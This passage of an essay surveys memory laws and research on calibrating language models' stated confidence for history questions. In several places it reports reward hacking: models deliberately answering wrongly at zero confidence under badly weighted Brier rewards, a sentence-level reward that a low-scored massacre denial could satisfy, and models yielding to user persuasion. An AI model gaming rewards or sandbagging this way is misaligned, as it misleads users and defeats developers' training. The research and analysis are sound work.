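In some countries the law narrows an assistant's choices before any of these standards apply. Some laws, such as those against Holocaust denial, protect findings that specialists accept. In November 2025 Paris prosecutors added Grok's claims about Auschwitz to an existing investigation of X. Other laws protect a state's preferred account. Russia has punished the "rehabilitation of Nazism" since 2014, and in 2016 its Supreme Court upheld a fine against Vladimir Luzgin for reposting a text stating that the Soviet Union and Germany jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September. China's rules place duties on AI services themselves.

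Calling the 1915 killings of Armenians a genocide is lawful in Cyprus but can lead to prosecution in Turkey. Cyprus made denying the genocide a crime in 2015. Turkey has a law against insulting the nation, under which a court convicted the journalist Hrant Dink in 2005 over his writing on Armenian identity. Prosecutors have used the same law against other people who discussed the genocide. In 2015, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the free speech of Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, by convicting him of denying that the killings were genocide.

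Such laws can also affect questions on which specialists still disagree. A 2006 Ukrainian law declares the famine of 1932–33 a genocide and makes public denial unlawful, though it sets no penalty. An assistant in Ukraine that accurately reported the scholarly dispute over whether the famine was a genocide could seem to contradict the law.

Most of these laws were written for people and publishers, and courts have rarely had to decide who is responsible for a sentence that a model generates. A cautious developer may block more than the law requires, especially in a small market. If OpenAI keeps its promise to mark legal omissions, users would at least know that something is missing, unless the law forbids the notice as well. An assistant that can't lawfully answer should not write "historians disagree" instead, because that would be a false claim about the evidence.

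## Training models to state uncertainty

Post-training could teach an assistant to express the right amount of doubt about each claim, but the usual methods often make it much more confident and only slightly more accurate.

### How tuning inflates confidence

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers to many kinds of request. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned three small open models and tested them before and after on the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. They took each model's confidence from its internal probabilities. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) for one of the sets of example answers they used.

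| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

Accuracy rose by only 1 to 5 percentage points. In Yoruba, which the example answers did not include, tuning made a model more confident but no more accurate.

Label smoothing, the remedy in the last column, changes what the model learns from each example. Ordinary tuning gives the next token in the example answer a target probability of 100% and every other token 0%, so the model always gains by becoming more certain. Smoothing moves a small share β of the probability away from that token and spreads it evenly over all K possible tokens:

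Smoothed target = (1 − β) × original target + β / K

Huang and colleagues used a β of 0.1. With only four possible tokens, the right one would have a target of 92.5% and the others 2.5% each. Smoothing barely changed accuracy and needed no extra examples in the languages it helped.

Tuning often damages calibration, but not always. In a second test, in 29 languages, tuning reduced Mistral's average error from 15.0% to about 13%, while smoothing lowered Llama's only from 15.9% to 15.3%.

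Label smoothing is a crude method for contested history because it applies the same uncertainty to every example, whether the answer states that millions died in the Ukrainian famine or gives a half-remembered date. It also spreads that uncertainty over every token in the vocabulary, although uncertainty about a death toll concerns only a few plausible figures.

### A reward for honest confidence

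Developers often follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For reasoning models the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and changed the reward to

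Reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q².

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

Once the model has chosen an answer, the probability p that the answer is right is fixed, so the model gets its highest average score, p², by stating a confidence q equal to p. Since p² grows with p, the model should choose the answer most likely to be right.

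A model might estimate a 60% chance that Stalin's directive against peasants leaving Ukraine dates from 22 January 1933, and a 30% chance that it dates from 23 January.

| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Answers 22 January and states 60% | 0.36 |
| Answers 22 January and states 100% | 0.20 |
| Answers 23 January and states 30% | 0.09 |
| Gives a date it knows is wrong and states 0% | 0 |

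The balance between the two terms is essential. With the Brier score alone, an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 at 60%, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible score. If the Brier term counts double, an honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then scores higher by deliberately answering wrongly, at 0% confidence, on every question it would probably get wrong.

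Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do learn this trick. A small Qwen model trained on the Brier score alone got almost every question wrong. With the double weight, its accuracy on the hardest questions in one reading test was 9.6%, against 21.0% under the ordinary reward, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With Damani and colleagues' equal weights, accuracy on that test stayed close to that under the ordinary reward. A developer who doubled the weight to make a history assistant more cautious could end up with one that no longer tries to answer the most disputed questions.

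Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

| Training | Accuracy on the training task | ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
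| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and the reward itself accounted for most of the drop in error. When the researchers only prompted the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty, its error fell from 37% to 34%.

The advantage over other methods was smaller in mathematics. A separate model trained to judge the first model's answers had the same calibration error of 10% and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). However, this method required running two large models.

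The 21% error on unfamiliar tests is the more relevant figure for history, because a developer is unlikely to have thousands of marked questions about disputed events. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

### Where the calibration reward falls short

A model can learn only from the confidence figures it produces during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before reinforcement learning, three models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. If a model almost never states 30% confidence, training has few chances to reward it for doing so.

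Training one of these models with the calibration reward lowered its calibration error, but its AUROC did not improve during training. The model had moved the few confidence figures it used most closer to its average accuracy. Between an easier and a harder mathematics test, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%. The reward still helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones, since the trained model's AUROC across eight mathematics tests was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

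Wang and colleagues' remedy is to show the model a full range of confidence figures first. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model succeeded 40% of the time, its right answers had a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of answers at each confidence level before applying the calibration reward. This cut the error from 14.5% to 8.6% in mathematics, and from 31.2% to 18.2% on general questions, which the training had not covered.

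A model can also lower its calibration error by learning how hard the whole test is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent whose steps succeeded only 5.7% of the time. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version of the reward, and this general drop produced much of the improvement in calibration. Its AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, so it also learned something about individual cases. The same shortcut would be harmful in history, because a model trained only on disputed questions could learn to sound doubtful about everything, including the Holocaust. The training set would therefore need plenty of settled facts.

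The Brier term may not be essential. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined it with a reward for diversity and a reward for coverage, meaning how many answers a user could accept at a chosen error rate. Removing the Brier term had little effect or helped.

These experiments score a single reply, but people argue with assistants, especially about their own country's past. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a question and then tried to persuade it to change its answer. The model's calibration error rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. They then trained a small separate network to estimate the model's confidence at each turn, which cut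 the second-turn calibration error on trivia questions from 26% to 2%. The network corrects only the confidence estimate, so it would not stop an assistant from giving in to a denial.

### Several answers with separate probabilities

A question about causes may call for several explanations, each with its own probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the calibration reward to cover several answers. The model lists a fixed number of answers with a confidence for each. Its reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared gap between each confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

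In a test of medical diagnosis, where a patient's symptoms could fit several conditions, the model listed three diagnoses. On average, 0.77 of the three were right, compared with 0.65 when a model trained to give one answer tried three times. But its first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the other model.

The format suits history, but the answer key could cause false balance. Suppose historians write the key for a question about why an event happened, and 90% of them favour one explanation while 10% favour another. If the key lists both as acceptable, both count as right, and training rewards the model for putting nearly 100% on each. The model's confidence would then reflect whether an explanation is acceptable rather than how well supported it is. To avoid this, the key would have to record how strongly historians support each explanation.

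### Long answers

Most answers about history are paragraphs long and contain many claims. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging such text by its effect on readers. It defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated predictions about related questions.

One method trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in two steps. First, many paragraphs on the same topic were sampled, and another model summarised them, stating its confidence in each claim according to how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band as a prize winner, the summary would express about 90% confidence. Llama 2 learned to write such summaries directly. In the second step, a simulated reader used Llama 2's paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and Llama 2's reward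 was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer.

The resulting model was much better calibrated than versions tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and to biographies, which the training had not included.

This approach has the right aim, since a hedge is useful only if readers understand it. But it calibrates the text for one kind of reader, and the same hedge can have a different effect in another language, as Rathi and colleagues found with Japanese.

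Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, instead train a model to put a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. During training, another model checks each sentence against evidence and gives it a factuality score f. With c as the stated confidence, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward for a sentence is proportional to

f × log c + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

plus a constant. For a false sentence, f is 0 and the result is −0.11 at 10% confidence but −2.30 at 90%, so confident errors are costly. The trained models were better calibrated than earlier methods on three sets of long answers, and about 20 times faster than methods that estimate confidence by sampling many answers.

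Sentence scores would make it easier to doubt one claim without doubting the rest, but a sentence can contain more than one claim. "The government took grain from Ukraine because it wanted to destroy the nation" joins an established fact to a disputed motive, and a single score of 6 out of 10 would misrepresent both. The confidence reward also doesn't penalise a false sentence if its score is low. An assistant could therefore deny a massacre, mark the denial 1 out of 10, and do well on this part of the reward, though the researchers add other rewards for text quality.

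The checker also needs good evidence. If it relies on search results that all copy one press release, the model will learn to be confident in that press release. Training for an assistant that searches should therefore include conflicting and duplicated sources, so that the assistant's confidence depends on the quality of what it finds.

### Learning when not to answer

A simpler aim is to teach the model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, found that language models struggle to decline when they should and that training them to reason often makes them worse at it.

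Tan and colleagues prove that the calibration reward belongs to the same family as Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers, which is t / (1 − t) at a confidence threshold t. Imagine that a model states confidence q and then plays Kalai and colleagues' game at every threshold at once, answering wherever t is below q and declining elsewhere. If each game has weight 2(1 − t), the totals are

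Right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

Wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t / (1 − t) dt = −q²

which is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Training with one threshold teaches the model a single cut-off, while the calibration reward leaves the cut-off to the user. A student looking for leads could accept answers at 40%, and an editor could insist on 95%.

Rewarding a model directly for expressing doubt can lead to reward hacking or overconfidence. *UCPO*, a method presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is designed to prevent both. It adjusts the reward for uncertain answers as the model improves and according to the difficulty of each question.

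A model can be wrong to decline a historical question even when nobody knows the answer. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should guess with almost no confidence or state with full confidence that the information is missing. When someone asks exactly how many people died in the Kazakh famine, "No exact count is possible, because no reliable mortality data survive" is correct and deserves high confidence. Scoring it as a refusal would teach the model to report its own ignorance instead of the field's uncertainty. To avoid this, the grader would have to accept an accurate account of the gap in the records as correct.

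### What to reward when there is no answer key

All of these rewards require a person or program to mark answers right or wrong. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method on multiple-choice questions and leaves open-ended answers that lack such marks to future work. Answers to a question such as why Stalin's government took so much grain from Ukraine can't be marked this way, so the reward has to come from another source.

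It could come from the spread of human judgements. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained a model to judge whether short texts were sarcastic, positive or offensive. Three to six people had labelled each text. The model gave a label, a reason and a confidence, and part of its reward was

1 − |model's probability − share of annotators|

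Another part rewarded the model for identifying what in the text might cause disagreement. The trained model performed about as well on the tasks, matched the human split better, and was less overconfident about borderline texts.

When only a few historians mark each question, scoring a model by the absolute gap between its stated confidence and the share of them who favour its answer can reward exaggeration. Suppose 90% of all historians would favour the same answer to each of many similar questions, and five chosen at random mark each one. All five will favour that answer about 59% of the time, so the model scores best by always stating 100%. Squaring the gap would make 90% the best-scoring answer.

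Choosing the annotators is harder than fixing the formula. If a developer asked members of the public in Turkey whether the killing of the Armenians was genocide, the reward could train the model towards the state's denial. A panel of specialists would be better, though the model would still have to present the result as a share of opinion. Lu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the example explanations of why people might disagree, and then had people check them. In history, this would risk training one model on another model's version of a dispute.

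Agreement among a model's answers is much easier to measure. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked a small Gemma model each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. In the preregistered version, the training set included only questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all the confidence targets were therefore high, and the model's AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

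Adding the other questions raised the AUROC to 0.77, but this result was exploratory and needs repeating. The model had learned to output a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22% of the time. Its overall accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own samples, but counting the right answers requires an answer key. Without one, a developer could only measure how often the answers agree, and a repeated error would look like knowledge. The model got 36.5% of the training questions wrong all ten times. On a disputed event, ten matching answers may show only that one account dominates the training text.

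Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general case for training models to be consistent. They propose scoring related answers together, for example giving 0 if two answers agree and −1 if they contradict each other, and they list consistency across languages as one possible goal. This would directly target contradictions between languages, which ordinary training can miss because it scores each answer separately.

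A reward for agreement across languages is the same whichever account the model adopts. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 90% in Ukrainian and 50% in Russian. Training could bring both to 90%, for a Brier score of 0.01, or both to 50%, for a score of 0.25. The average score before training was 0.13, so the second outcome would make the model consistent but less accurate. The model might well adopt the account with the most text, often the English one. It could also earn the reward by answering "historians disagree" to every question in every language.

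Pres and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend combining consistency with a reward based on known answers. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users. For history, the known answers could come from disputes that new documents have settled. A developer could give the model only the evidence available in 1988, ask it whether Stalin knew of the starvation by late 1932, and score its confidence against what the archives later showed. But current models have already been trained on text about the archives, so a fair test would need documents released after a model's training ended.
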